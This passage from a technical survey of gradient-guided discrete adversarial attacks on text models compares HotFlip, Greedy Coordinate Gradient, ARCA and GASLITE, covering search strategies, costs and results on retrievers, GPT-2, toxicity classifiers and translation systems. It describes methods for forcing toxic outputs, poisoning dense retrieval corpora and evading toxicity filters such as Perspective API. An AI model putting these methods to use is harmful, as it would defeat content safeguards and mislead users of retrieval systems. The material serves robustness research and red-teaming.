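| DPR-nq | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Choosing candidates by gradient rather than at random roughly doubles the success rate on ANCE. It adds much less on Contriever, where random candidates already succeed four times out of five, and makes almost no difference on DPR-nq, where both searches nearly always fail.

Su and colleagues then kept the shortlist at 150 candidates but filled it with the top five tokens at each of the 30 positions, instead of the top 150 at one random position. They did this because most of the good candidates were near the top in the comparison of rankings. The change raised the success rate on ANCE from 65.7% to 80.9%. On Contriever, the new shortlist contained the best candidate from any of the three methods more than 85% of the time, while the single-position gradient shortlist contained it less than 13% of the time. Part of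 the gain must come from looking at 30 positions instead of one, and a test with a random shortlist spread over all the positions would have shown how much.

*How Perturbations Propagate* includes another random control, on language models. It uses 300 passages of at least 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The gradient-guided attack tries to change 5% or 30% of the tokens, checking 50 shortlisted replacements at each position. For every substitution the attack makes, the control puts a random token at the same position. The loss is the average negative log-probability the model assigns per token.

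| Model | 5%, gradient | 5%, random | 30%, gradient | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The gradient-guided attack does more damage than random tokens in every row. GPT-2's loss on unaltered text is 3.92. At 30%, the attack raises it by 7.1 and random tokens raise it by 4.6. Both change the same positions, so the difference must come from the choice of tokens.

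But the control does not isolate the gradient's effect, because the attack ran the model on 50 candidates and kept the best, while the random tokens were not checked. In an appendix test with GPT-2 at 30%, a shortlist of one token gives a loss of 8.91 and a shortlist of 100 gives 11.65. Each of the first few extra candidates adds about 0.22, and each one between 50 and 100 adds about 0.01. The top-ranked token alone gives a loss only 0.39 above the random control's 8.52. This comparison slightly understates the gradient's effect, since the attack leaves a position unchanged if no shortlisted token would raise the loss, which presumably happens more often with one candidate. Even so, most of the 2.5-point gap appears only when the attack chooses among several candidates. Measuring the gradient's contribution would require a control that checks 50 random tokens at each position, as the random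 search on retrievers did with its candidates.

Random tokens may also do well here because the study appears to compute the loss on the altered text itself. A new token then affects the loss both by changing the context for later tokens and by being a token the model has to predict from earlier ones. The gradient at the token's embedding covers only the effect on later predictions. A random token is nearly always improbable in its position, so it raises the loss even though it was chosen without the gradient.

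### Ranks and real improvements in Gemma 2 2B

*ADAPT* examined how a candidate's rank relates to its real effect. The task is to find a prompt that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Google's Gemma 2 2B language model. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's internal activity into many components, few of which are active at once. Using the negative of the feature's activation as the loss turns the attack method into a way to find out what the feature responds to.

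The experiment used 50 features from different layers. For each feature, the researchers replayed the two stored runs of Greedy Coordinate Gradient that had ended with the highest and lowest activation. They generated 128 new single-token changes to the prompts. Half came from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and half from the model's predictions of likely tokens, without regard to the gradient. For every change that raised the activation, they recorded the size of the increase and where the gradient had ranked the change.

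Among the gradient's top 1,024 candidates, improvements were almost equally common at every rank. The highest ranks still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the ranking is noisy but occasionally has a very good candidate near the top.

The estimate still carries some information about which tokens will help. When the researchers drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among the better-ranked ones. The top 1,024 are already a selected group, so a near-uniform spread among them is weak evidence about the rest of the vocabulary.

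The candidates from the model's own predictions revealed a bias in the estimate. Many of the improvements had very good gradient ranks, but another cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had very bad ones. The estimate seems to overrate certain common tokens and consistently underrate others that do help. *ADAPT* does not explain why, but the gradients at different positions and steps may have a direction in common, which would favour the same tokens every time. A longer shortlist would do little for a token that the estimate always ranks near the bottom.

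The task may also be unusually hard for a linear method. Some features respond to only one token in the vocabulary, which *ADAPT* compares to a needle in a haystack. The slope at an unrelated token is unlikely to point towards that one.

### Averaging gradients over several tokens

All of these searches take the gradient at the current text. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, tried taking it at several nearby texts and averaging. Their algorithm, ARCA, searches for prompts that make a language model produce a given kind of output. To choose a token for position $i$, it puts $k$ random tokens $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ there one at a time, computes a gradient for each, and scores every token $v$ in the vocabulary by

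$$\tilde{s}_i(v) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v^\top \, \nabla_{e_{v_j}} s(v_j),$$

where $s(v_j)$ is the quantity to maximise when $v_j$ is at position $i$. Each term comes from a linear approximation around $v_j$, namely $s(v_j) + (e_v - e_{v_j})^\top \nabla_{e_{v_j}} s(v_j)$. The formula drops the parts without $v$, which matter only for comparing positions, because ARCA works through the positions in turn. It then runs the model on the highest-scoring tokens and keeps the best.

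Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging helps by reducing the variance of the approximation and by describing the loss better across the whole vocabulary. A linear approximation made at a single point gets worse with distance from that point. The flat unit from earlier shows how averaging could work. At $u = -0.5$ the slope is 0 and all the candidates tie. Suppose 8 of 32 random tokens give a positive $u$. The slope is 1 for those 8 and 0 for the other 24, so the average is 0.25. The scores now rise with $u$, so the candidate that gives $u = 2$ correctly ranks above those that leave the unit inactive, although its estimated effect, 0.25 × 2.5 ≈ 0.6, is still well below the true effect of 2.

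To test ARCA, the researchers fixed an output and searched for a prompt that would produce it. The outputs were short phrases from online comments that annotators had rated as toxic. The main comparison was with AutoPrompt, an earlier search method that uses a single gradient at the current token. On three-token phrases with a GPT-2 model of 762 million parameters, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. These figures leave out phrases for which no run of any method found a prompt, since some of these may have no such prompt.

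ARCA also differs from AutoPrompt when the search can change the output. The gradient at an output token measures how that token affects later ones, but not how probable the token itself is after the earlier ones, so at the last output token the gradient of the log-probability is 0. The same omission probably affects the GPT-2 and Qwen comparison. ARCA gets the missing probabilities from an ordinary forward pass, which computes them exactly for the whole vocabulary. When the output is fixed, this correction doesn't affect the ranking, so Jones and colleagues attribute the difference between 58% and 29% to averaging.

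ARCA's gains over AutoPrompt were smaller in a second test with fixed outputs, the names of the 100 US senators. On GPT-2, ARCA found a prompt 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. When the prompt could contain only lowercase tokens, the figures were 55% and 30%. On the larger GPT-J, they were 58% and 50% without the restriction, and 41% and 26% with it.

ARCA also does more computation per step. Both methods checked 32 candidates, but ARCA computed 32 gradients and AutoPrompt computed one. If a gradient counts as two forward passes, ARCA used about 96 passes per step and AutoPrompt used about 34. A fairer test would have given AutoPrompt the same number of passes, enough to check about 94 candidates. However, a graphics card can compute the 32 gradients together, and Jones and colleagues report that ARCA was consistently much faster than AutoPrompt overall.

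*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) extended gradient averaging to embedding models, which dense retrievers use to turn text into vectors. Its attack, GASLITE, makes 50 copies of the text it is optimising, replaces one random token in each, and averages the copies' gradients at every position. It also changes the usual search by replacing tokens at several positions for each gradient computation and by rejecting token sequences that would change when converted to text and back. Removing any one of these three changes lowered the attack's success by 5% to 16%.

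This supports averaging, but GASLITE averages differently from ARCA. ARCA puts all its random tokens at the position it is about to change. GASLITE spreads 50 replacements over a text of 100 tokens, so any given position is changed in only 0.5 copies on average. Its averaged gradient for a position comes almost entirely from copies that change a different position. Averaging over these copies can smooth out interactions between positions, but it does little to reduce the error from the large distance between the old and new embeddings. The gain on embedding models therefore fits the conjecture about variance better than the one about distance.

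### When the gradient is worth its cost

Computing a gradient takes about as much compute as checking two or three more candidates. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, an attacker who checks a shortlist gains more from using the gradient to choose it than from adding two or three random candidates, as the comparison of 30 candidates with 900 shows. Gradients also take up a small part of the compute in a thorough search. In each round, GASLITE tries 128 tokens at each of 20 positions, which takes about 2,560 forward passes, and its 50 gradients add the equivalent of 100 to 150 more.

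The gradient helps less when there are few options. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared gradient-chosen edits with random ones in their translation systems, making one edit per word without checking any of them. For flips, where each letter has dozens of possible replacements, gradient-chosen edits lowered the German system's BLEU score to 4.50, while random ones lowered it to 6.87. For swaps of neighbouring letters, random edits did slightly more damage, lowering the score to 4.74, compared with 4.94 for gradient-chosen ones. A six-letter word allows only five such swaps, so an attacker could try them all.

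The gradient's advantage over random edits also depends on the attacker's goal. A random typo in every word was enough to ruin these translation systems' output, so better-chosen edits could do little more damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore argue against judging attacks by untargeted damage to a brittle system. When the goal was to remove one particular word from the translation and keep the rest, the gradient-based attack was clearly more successful than random edits. Few edits achieve such a specific goal, so random search rarely finds one.

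A search can also find good candidates without the gradient. *ADAPT* compared Greedy Coordinate Gradient with a beam search that builds prompts from the model's own predictions and needs no backward pass. The gradient method reached a higher activation than the beam search on 56.4% of 486 features. It did better in the early layers, while the beam search did better in the last ones. The linear estimate may be less reliable for late layers because more nonlinear steps separate them from the embeddings, although late features could be harder to find for other reasons. The two methods tended to fail on different features, and a combination of them beat the gradient method on 70.4% of features.

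If the attacker checks the shortlist, the gradient itself can be approximate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass in Greedy Coordinate Gradient with a predicted gradient and leaves the rest of the search unchanged, so the attack still chooses the final token by its true loss. An attack that skips this check depends much more on the gradient's accuracy. GPT-2's loss of 8.91 with a single candidate suggests that the top-ranked token may do little damage on its own.

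## Combining several changes

One flip changed the label of the Soweto story, but many texts need several. The attacker then has to find the set of flips within the budget that raises the loss most. There are about $10^{64}$ ways to make exactly 20 flips in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 symbols. For attacks on words, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, count $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions of a text with $W$ words and $T$ possible replacements for each. Twenty words with ten synonyms each allow about $7 \times 10^{20}$ versions.

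### Why the effects of flips don't add up

HotFlip's linear estimates for flips at different positions add up. If they were exact, an attacker could find the best 20 flips by taking the best flip at each position and keeping the 20 with the highest scores. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that this linear version can be solved in polynomial time. They also proved that the exact problem is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time.

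Choosing several flips is difficult because their effects interact. Two typos in one word may do little more damage than one, because the first has already made the word unrecognisable to the model. Other flips do damage only as a pair. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0, u)$, starts at $u = -1$, and each of two flips raises $u$ by 0.8. Either flip alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 0.6.

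Lei and colleagues also worked out when a simple step-by-step search is safe. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing only the positions in the set $S$. The function is submodular if a position $i$ helps less when the attacker has already changed more positions:

$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } i \notin T.$$

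In that case a greedy search, which adds the best position at each step, reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. They proved that two simplified networks have this property. One is a convolutional network whose filter windows don't overlap and whose output weights are never negative, provided that no replacement lowers any filter's response. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit and positive weights. The guarantee doesn't cover the first model HotFlip attacked, which had overlapping windows and 500 units in each LSTM layer. It also assumes that the search uses the true effect of each change, which HotFlip only estimates.

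### All the flips from one gradient

The fastest attack computes the gradient once and makes the $r$ highest-scoring flips together, where $r$ is the budget. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this method in 2017 to generate examples during adversarial training, where speed matters most. It would be the right method if the loss were linear in the input. On a real network, the highest-scoring flips may fall in the same few words, where they are especially likely to interact.

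For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed the one-shot search to pick the best edit for each word separately and make all the edits in parallel. This avoids sorting the scores for the whole text and spreads the edits across it. But the attack always changes every word it can, including words that hardly affect the output. Each estimate also assumes that the rest of the sentence is unchanged, when nearly all the other words change too.

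### Greedy search and beam search

A greedy search makes the highest-scoring flip in the whole text, computes a new gradient on the altered text, and repeats this until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Each new gradient reflects the flips already made, and each forward pass shows whether the attack has succeeded. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used greedy search to remove a chosen word from German-to-English translations, it needed about 1,900 queries to the model, while random edits needed 7,800. The running times were still similar, because the gradient attack also has to run backward passes and sort the scores.

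A greedy search keeps its first flip even if a different one would have led to a better combination. Suppose flips A, B and C raise the loss by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 on their own. A and B together raise it by 1.2, A and C by 1.1, and B and C by 2.0. With a budget of two flips, greedy search takes A, then B, and raises the loss by only 1.2.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly altered texts at once. The number it keeps is the beam width, $b$. Each step works as follows:

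1. Run one forward and one backward pass on each of the $b$ texts.
2. Score every possible next flip in every text.
3. Keep the $b$ altered texts with the highest scores.

With a width of 2, the search in the example keeps both A and B after the first step, then extends B with C and reaches 2.0. Greedy search is the same procedure with a width of 1.

Step 3 has to compare texts that come from different parents. Ebrahimi and colleagues originally did this by adding up the estimates along the path. Write $\hat{\Delta}(x, c)$ for the estimated loss change when flip $c$ is the next change to text $x$. If $x_0$ is the original text, $x_1$ is the text after flip $c_1$, and $x_2$ is the text after $c_1$ and $c_2$, the original score for a path of three flips is

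$$S_{\text{2017}} = \hat{\Delta}(x_0, c_1) + \hat{\Delta}(x_1, c_2) + \hat{\Delta}(x_2, c_3).$$

By the time the search considers $c_3$, it has already run the model on $x_2$ and knows the true loss there. The 2018 version therefore replaces the earlier estimates with that loss:

$$S_{\text{2018}} = J(x_2) + \hat{\Delta}(x_2, c_3).$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the revised score performed better, but give no figures. The revised score needs no extra passes and estimates only the last flip's effect. Both scores rank flips that extend the same text in the same order because the earlier terms are equal, so the revision can help a beam search but makes no difference to a greedy search.

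In the earlier three-symbol example, changing "ab" to "cb" and then to "ca" raises the loss from 0.049 to 1.313 and then to 2.127. The original score adds the estimates for the two changes, 0.190 and 0.731, to get 0.921, less than half of the true rise of 2.078. The revised score adds the second estimate to the actual loss after the first change, which gives 1.313 + 0.731 = 2.044, close to the final loss of 2.127.

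The order of the flips still affects the score. If the search reaches "ca" through "aa" instead, the original score is 0.524 and the revised score is 0.604, although the final text is the same. An implementation should merge identical texts reached by different routes, or they will take up several places in the beam.

### What each search costs

Measuring every flip's true effect takes about $b \, r \, L \, |V|$ forward passes, where $b$ is the beam width, $r$ is the maximum number of flips, $L$ is the number of characters in the text and $|V|$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet. HotFlip's beam search takes $br$ forward passes and $br$ backward passes. The table compares the two methods for at most 20 flips, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

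| Search | Forward passes with gradient | Backward passes with gradient | Forward passes if the search tries every flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 1 | 14,000 |
| Greedy | 20 | 20 | 280,000 |
| Beam of width 10 | 200 | 200 | 2,800,000 |

The figures for exhaustive search are slightly too high because they include replacing a symbol with itself and assume a full beam from the first step. If a backward pass takes as much arithmetic as two forward passes, the gradient-based beam search uses the equivalent of 600 forward passes, still fewer than the 14,000 needed to try every possible flip once. The model can process the ten texts in a beam together, but the 20 steps have to run one after another.

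### What a wider search gains

Yoo and colleagues measured the benefit of a wider beam while keeping the allowed replacements fixed. They attacked BERT, a language model they had trained to classify Yelp reviews, by replacing words with synonyms from three sources, including HowNet and WordNet, which are databases of word meanings. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of queries per review in brackets.

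| Synonym source | Greedy | Beam of width 4 | Beam of width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 39.5% (810) | 42.0% (2,857) | 42.7% (5,546) |
| HowNet | 93.2% (3,668) | 95.0% (10,766) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| WordNet | 63.2% (1,480) | 65.9% (5,033) | 67.3% (9,674) |

A beam width of 8 adds two to four percentage points but requires five to seven times as many queries. These searches run the model on every candidate, so the beam only has to make up for greedy search's failure to consider later changes. With HotFlip, a wider beam also gives some protection against bad gradient estimates, so it may help more.

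A method that takes less computation ranks the words once, then tries the synonyms for each word in that order. With the embedding synonyms, ranking by the size of the gradient gave a success rate of 33.2% with 55 queries, while random order gave 29.9% with 61. With WordNet synonyms, random order did as well as the gradient ranking. The size of the gradient at a word is a weak guide to where a synonym will do damage, perhaps because it doesn't depend on which synonyms are available.

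To account for interactions between changes, Lei and colleagues pick the five words with the largest gradients, test combinations of replacements for them, and keep the best combination. They compared this method with a greedy search that runs the model on each candidate and with a method that relies on the linear estimate. The table gives success rates against a convolutional classifier when the attacks could replace up to 20% of the words.

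| Method | Fake news | Spam | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Five words jointly | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The joint search also took about a fifth to a quarter as long as the greedy search. But the classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units during the attack, and Lei and colleagues acknowledge that this noise can hide the effect of a single replacement. This gives the joint search, which changes five words at a time, an advantage in the comparison. Trying every combination is also practical only when each word has few replacements. With the maximum of 15 for each of the five words, there would be about a million combinations.

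Keeping several texts helps less if they are nearly the same. *ADAPT* divides its prompts into groups and keeps the best prompt in each, so that variants of one early success don't displace the rest. In its tests of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, runs from the same starting prompt often reached very different activations, with a typical spread of 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. This suggests that the search often settles on a prompt that no single change improves much.

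### The gradient proposes and a forward pass decides

All the searches in this section so far choose the next flip by its gradient estimate. The attacks on retrievers and language models described earlier instead used the gradient to shortlist candidates, then ran the model to choose among them. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) took this second approach in a search called HotFlip+, which attacked a character-level classifier of toxic comments and tried to bring its toxicity score below 0.5.

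HotFlip+ keeps a beam of three texts. At each step it computes the estimate for every flip and discards any flip whose estimate is no higher than the lowest in the new beam. It runs the classifier on the remaining flips, and adds a flip to the new beam only if its measured toxicity is lower than that of the most toxic text there. The number of remaining flips isn't fixed, so the number of forward passes varies.

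Gil and colleagues compared HotFlip+ with ordinary HotFlip at three beam widths. About 15% of the comments were mostly repeated profanities and needed many flips, so the table also gives the average for the other 85%. The times are calculated from the reported speed ratios and the one absolute time in the paper.

| Search | Flips, all comments | Flips, other 85% | Time per flip | Time per attack |
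|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, width 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 0.07 s | 1.0 s |
| HotFlip, width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 0.26 s | 1.2 s |
| HotFlip, width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 0.52 s | 2.3 s |
| HotFlip+, width 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 2.03 s | 6.5 s |

Nearly all of the reduction in flips from a wider beam comes from the difficult 15% of comments, where the averages imply about 80 flips for greedy search and 18 for a beam of width 5. Greedy search is only slightly faster overall, because it needs three times as many flips. Going from width 5 to 10 doubles the time and saves almost no flips. HotFlip+ needs fewer flips than either width, even with a narrower beam, so checking candidates reduced the number of flips more than widening the beam did. However, each attack took almost three times as long as with width 10.

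Later attacks usually fix the length of the shortlist. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) check 100 candidates at one random position per step. With up to 5,000 steps, they may check 500,000 candidates for a single 50-token passage. The existing code took four hours per passage because it computed gradients separately for each of many search queries. Li et al. cut this to 15 minutes without changing the search, mainly by averaging the queries' vectors and attacking the average.

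A search that picks positions at random can also waste passes by returning to a position where it has already tried the whole shortlist. Su and colleagues avoid this by moving to the next-ranked tokens at every position whenever a step brings no improvement.

Zhuang, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Generative Motion Planning with Geometry-Guided Token Search*, repair robot movements represented as sequences of tokens. They use the linear score only to shortlist replacement tokens, because it misses interactions between replacements. Their method computes scores for several positions at once, then tests the shortlisted tokens one position at a time. It makes each successful change immediately, so the next test includes it. This catches harmful interactions without computing a new gradient after every change.

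### Imitating the search without gradients

HotFlip runs a new search for every text, and Gil and colleagues asked whether a second network could learn from many finished searches. They ran the attack on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier's toxicity score fell below 0.15. Each flip in a successful search became a training example, with the text before the flip as the input and the position and new character as the target output. HotFlip+ produced about 46,000 examples.

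The second network, DistFlip, reads the comment with a bidirectional LSTM. One output layer scores the positions and another scores 96 possible characters at each position. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, one for choosing the wrong position and one for choosing the wrong character there. To attack a comment, the network makes its top-ranked flip and then reads the altered text to choose the next. Each flip takes 12 milliseconds and needs no gradient from the classifier.

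The version trained on HotFlip+ needed 5.05 flips on average, slightly more than HotFlip with a beam of 5 or 10, but completed an attack 19 to 39 times faster. Random flipping needed 56 flips. A version trained on 64,000 examples from searches with a beam of width 5 needed 8.6 flips, so the quality of the search it imitated seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

DistFlip also worked against the 2019 version of Google's Perspective API, a classifier whose parameters the attackers could not see. An average of five flips lowered the toxicity score of 136 comments from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of them lost the "toxic" label. Making DistFlip's training examples still required white-box access to a similar classifier. In a related approach, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* predicts gradients with a linear regression on the model's hidden state, which makes attacks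 much faster but less often successful.

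## What the attack did to character-level models

Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a character-level news classifier and then character-level translation systems. Edits chosen by gradient nearly always made the classifier mislabel the article, while random edits almost never did. With the translation systems, how much the gradient helped depended on the attacker's goal.

### Attacks on news stories

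The classifier sorts AG's News stories into four equally common classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. It was trained on 120,000 stories and mislabels 8.27% of the 7,600 unaltered test stories. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test stories with a beam search of width 10. The attack could flip, insert or delete letters, up to 10% of the characters in a story. No edit could produce a word in the vocabulary, because turning one real word into another might change the story's meaning and therefore its correct label.

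An attack counted as successful only if the classifier's confidence in a wrong class reached a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, more than 90% of attacks succeeded. A greedy search did less well, especially at high thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight letters in a 200-character story. *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (Ebrahimi, 2018), a doctoral dissertation that covers these experiments in more detail, gives an average of 5.28% at 0.9.

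About 30% of the successful attacks needed only one or two edits. The change from "mood" to "mooP" in the Soweto story is one of them. In another, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" in a story about the British politician Gordon Brown switched the classifier's label from World, with 75% confidence, to Business, with 94% confidence.

In Ebrahimi's tests, making as many random changes as HotFlip made fooled the classifier only 2.7% of the time at the 0.5 level. Running the beam search with random numbers in place of the gradient raised this to 6.2%. The search procedure alone therefore explains little of HotFlip's success on this classifier.

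The dissertation also compares the three types of edit on texts of up to 25 words. The last column covers texts that the classifier had mislabelled before the attack.

| Edit | Average number of edits | Correct label became wrong | Wrong label became correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 3.64 | 99.39% | 15.62% |
| Insertion | 3.95 | 82.92% | 40.10% |
| Deletion | 4.69 | 79.26% | 32.81% |

Flips worked better than insertions or deletions, and they were the least likely to correct a mistake by accident. Deletions give the attacker far fewer options, since each position allows only one. Insertions offer as many letters as flips do, so their lower success rate may come from the gradient estimate, which is less reliable for edits that shift the rest of the word. When all three types were available, about 80% of the edits were flips, partly because the scoring rule penalised edits that shift letters.

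The attack also missed some single edits that would have fooled the classifier. On a sample of short texts averaging 44 characters, Ebrahimi compared HotFlip with a beam search that ran the classifier on every possible change. Both eventually fooled the classifier on every text. The exhaustive search needed only one edit for 59% of the texts, compared with 34% for HotFlip. HotFlip needed about one more edit on average but was about 90 times faster.

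The altered stories were much less effective against another model. Ebrahimi gave the flipped stories that had fooled the first classifier to a second character-level network, which reads text as one continuous string without dividing it into words. The second network's error rate was 9.07% on the original stories, 9.63% after random flips and 12.20% after HotFlip's flips. An attacker without access to the second network's parameters would therefore have raised its error rate by only about three percentage points. Gil and colleagues later transferred attacks between toxicity classifiers more successfully, perhaps because a few abusive words largely determine a comment's score.

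### Whether people could still classify the stories

An altered story exposes a classifier error only if it still belongs to its original class. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on 600 stories that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each class. They altered half of the stories so that the classifier mislabelled all 300, then asked at least three crowd workers to classify each of the 600. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

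This shows that readers could usually still identify the topic after the attack. The workers only had to choose a topic, so their answers don't show whether they noticed the typos. A capital letter in the middle of a word is easy to see, and a spelling checker could flag most of the altered words because the attack wasn't allowed to produce real words. Liang and colleagues had tested separately whether readers noticed changes, by asking them to find the changes.

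On four stories, every worker chose the same wrong class. Ebrahimi attributes most of these errors to ambiguous topics. For example, the workers labelled a story about a trade dispute between the European Union and the United States as World, while the dataset labels it as Business. In another story, about a PC museum for sale on eBay, the attack had made the main clue, "PC museum", unreadable, and the workers chose Business instead of Science and Technology.

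### Why one letter moves a word so far

The classifier builds a vector for each word from its letters, so Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at how a typo changes that vector. For each altered word, they took the output of the highway layers, the last step before the LSTM, and listed the real words with the most similar vectors. None of the altered words in their table has the original word among its five nearest neighbours.

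| Original | Altered | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| you | yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

A word-level model would treat all six altered words as the same unknown word, so the attacker could not choose what replaced the original. The character-level network's vector space is much more crowded, and Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that small changes are therefore more likely to cause errors. For example, the network gives "loral" a vector closer to that of "moral" than to that of "local". The rule against real words stops the attacker from writing "moral", but a misspelling can have much the same effect.

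The network also needs to be sensitive to single letters. "Moral" and "coral" differ by one letter and have unrelated meanings, so a model that works from spelling must be able to give them very different vectors. But it learned these distinctions from real words, and ordinary training doesn't teach it that "loral" is probably a misspelling of "local".

Deletions did less harm to some words. Ebrahimi points out that deletions often preserve information such as a word's prefix or tense. For example, the neighbours of "actr" still concern acting, and most neighbours of "owered" are still past-tense forms.

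The words in the table are selected examples, so they don't show how far a typical typo moves a word's vector. Ebrahimi measured the average squared distance between the vectors of original and altered words, and found that gradient-chosen edits moved the vectors much further than random ones, both before and after the highway layers. This fits the low success rate of random edits on news stories, since most random typos move a word's vector less.

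### Translation with no specific goal

Translation systems were much easier to disrupt. In a first experiment, Ebrahimi attacked systems trained on 800,000 pairs of German and English sentences from the Europarl corpus. An altered sentence can have a different translation that is just as good, so an attack counted as successful only if it lowered the BLEU score by a minimum amount. HotFlip lowered the score by at least one point in about 90% of attempts. It changed fewer than 3% of characters on average, and 60% of the altered texts contained a single edit.

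One edit can change the meaning of a translation. The German-to-English system correctly translated a sentence as "Local media blamed Russia for the incident." After the attack inserted one letter into the German word for Russia, the translation became "Local media were responsible for the incident."

Random edits also worked far more often on translation than on news stories, although they changed only as many characters as HotFlip did. Ebrahimi suggests that this is because a translation has many words that can go wrong, whereas a classifier produces one label. The different measures of success probably contribute too. Random typos that only lower a classifier's confidence in the correct class count as a failure, while any sufficiently large drop in BLEU counts as a success in translation.

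For the main experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained systems to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English, using 122,000 to 235,000 sentence pairs per language. The networks process characters with the same kind of filters as the news classifier. The untargeted attack is the one-shot search with one edit per word, and the attacker chooses each edit by gradient or at random. The table gives the BLEU scores after the attack, so lower numbers mean more damage.

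| Edit | French, gradient | French, random | German, gradient | German, random | Czech, gradient | Czech, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.50 | 6.87 | 4.31 | 6.09 |
| Insertion | 4.74 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 5.86 |
| Deletion | 4.99 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.73 | 6.30 | 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.74 | 6.05 | 5.82 |

On unaltered text, the systems scored 37.54 for French, 31.81 for German and 26.44 for Czech. Those scores come from a slightly better decoding method, so comparisons with the scores under attack are approximate. Even random flips removed more than three quarters of the score. Using the gradient to choose edits helped most with flips. With swaps, random edits did slightly more damage than gradient-chosen ones on both Czech and German.

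Because the systems were this brittle, Ebrahimi and colleagues preferred to compare attacks that have a specific goal.

### Removing a chosen word

In a controlled attack, the attacker tries to remove one word from the translation and leave the rest alone. This could hide a person's name, or change the meaning of a sentence by removing "not" or "joked". The attacker maximises $J(x, y_t)$, the loss on the target word $t$, instead of the loss on the whole translation, but the method is otherwise the same. A greedy search makes one edit at a time, up to 20% of the characters.

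In one example, the system translates a German sentence about a woman named Auguste and renders her name as "Augustine". After the attack inserts two letters into her name, the system renders it as "Rutgers", and the rest of the translation is unchanged. Even before the attack, the system had mistranslated "1901" as "1931" and "Frankfurt" as "France".

To measure success, Ebrahimi and colleagues compare the attack with a perfect one. Let $T$ be the original translation, $T_{\text{adv}}$ the translation after the attack, and $T_p$ a copy of $T$ in which a placeholder replaces the target word. The attack succeeds if

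$$\frac{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_{\text{adv}})}{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the rest must survive. The denominator is needed because even a perfect attack lowers BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words. Suppose the original translation has ten different words and the target is the fifth. Replacing only that word leaves 9 of 10 single words, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is about 66 on a scale of 100. If the attack also changes the last word, BLEU falls to about 53 and the ratio is 0.80. That attack succeeds at $\alpha = 0.7$ and fails at $\alpha = 0.9$.

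The ratio makes sense only for attacks that have removed the target word, because an unchanged translation has a BLEU score of 100 against itself and would pass easily. The ratio also drops sharply when the rest of the translation changes. In one case the attack removed a swear word but also changed the end of the translation, and the ratio was only 0.52.

The gradient-based attack succeeded clearly more often than random edits in all three languages. The table shows how much less work it needed.

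| Source language | Character changes, gradient | Character changes, random | Queries, gradient | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The query counts appear to be totals for the roughly 1,100 test sentences in each language. That would mean one or two queries per sentence for the gradient-based attack and between five and eight for random edits.

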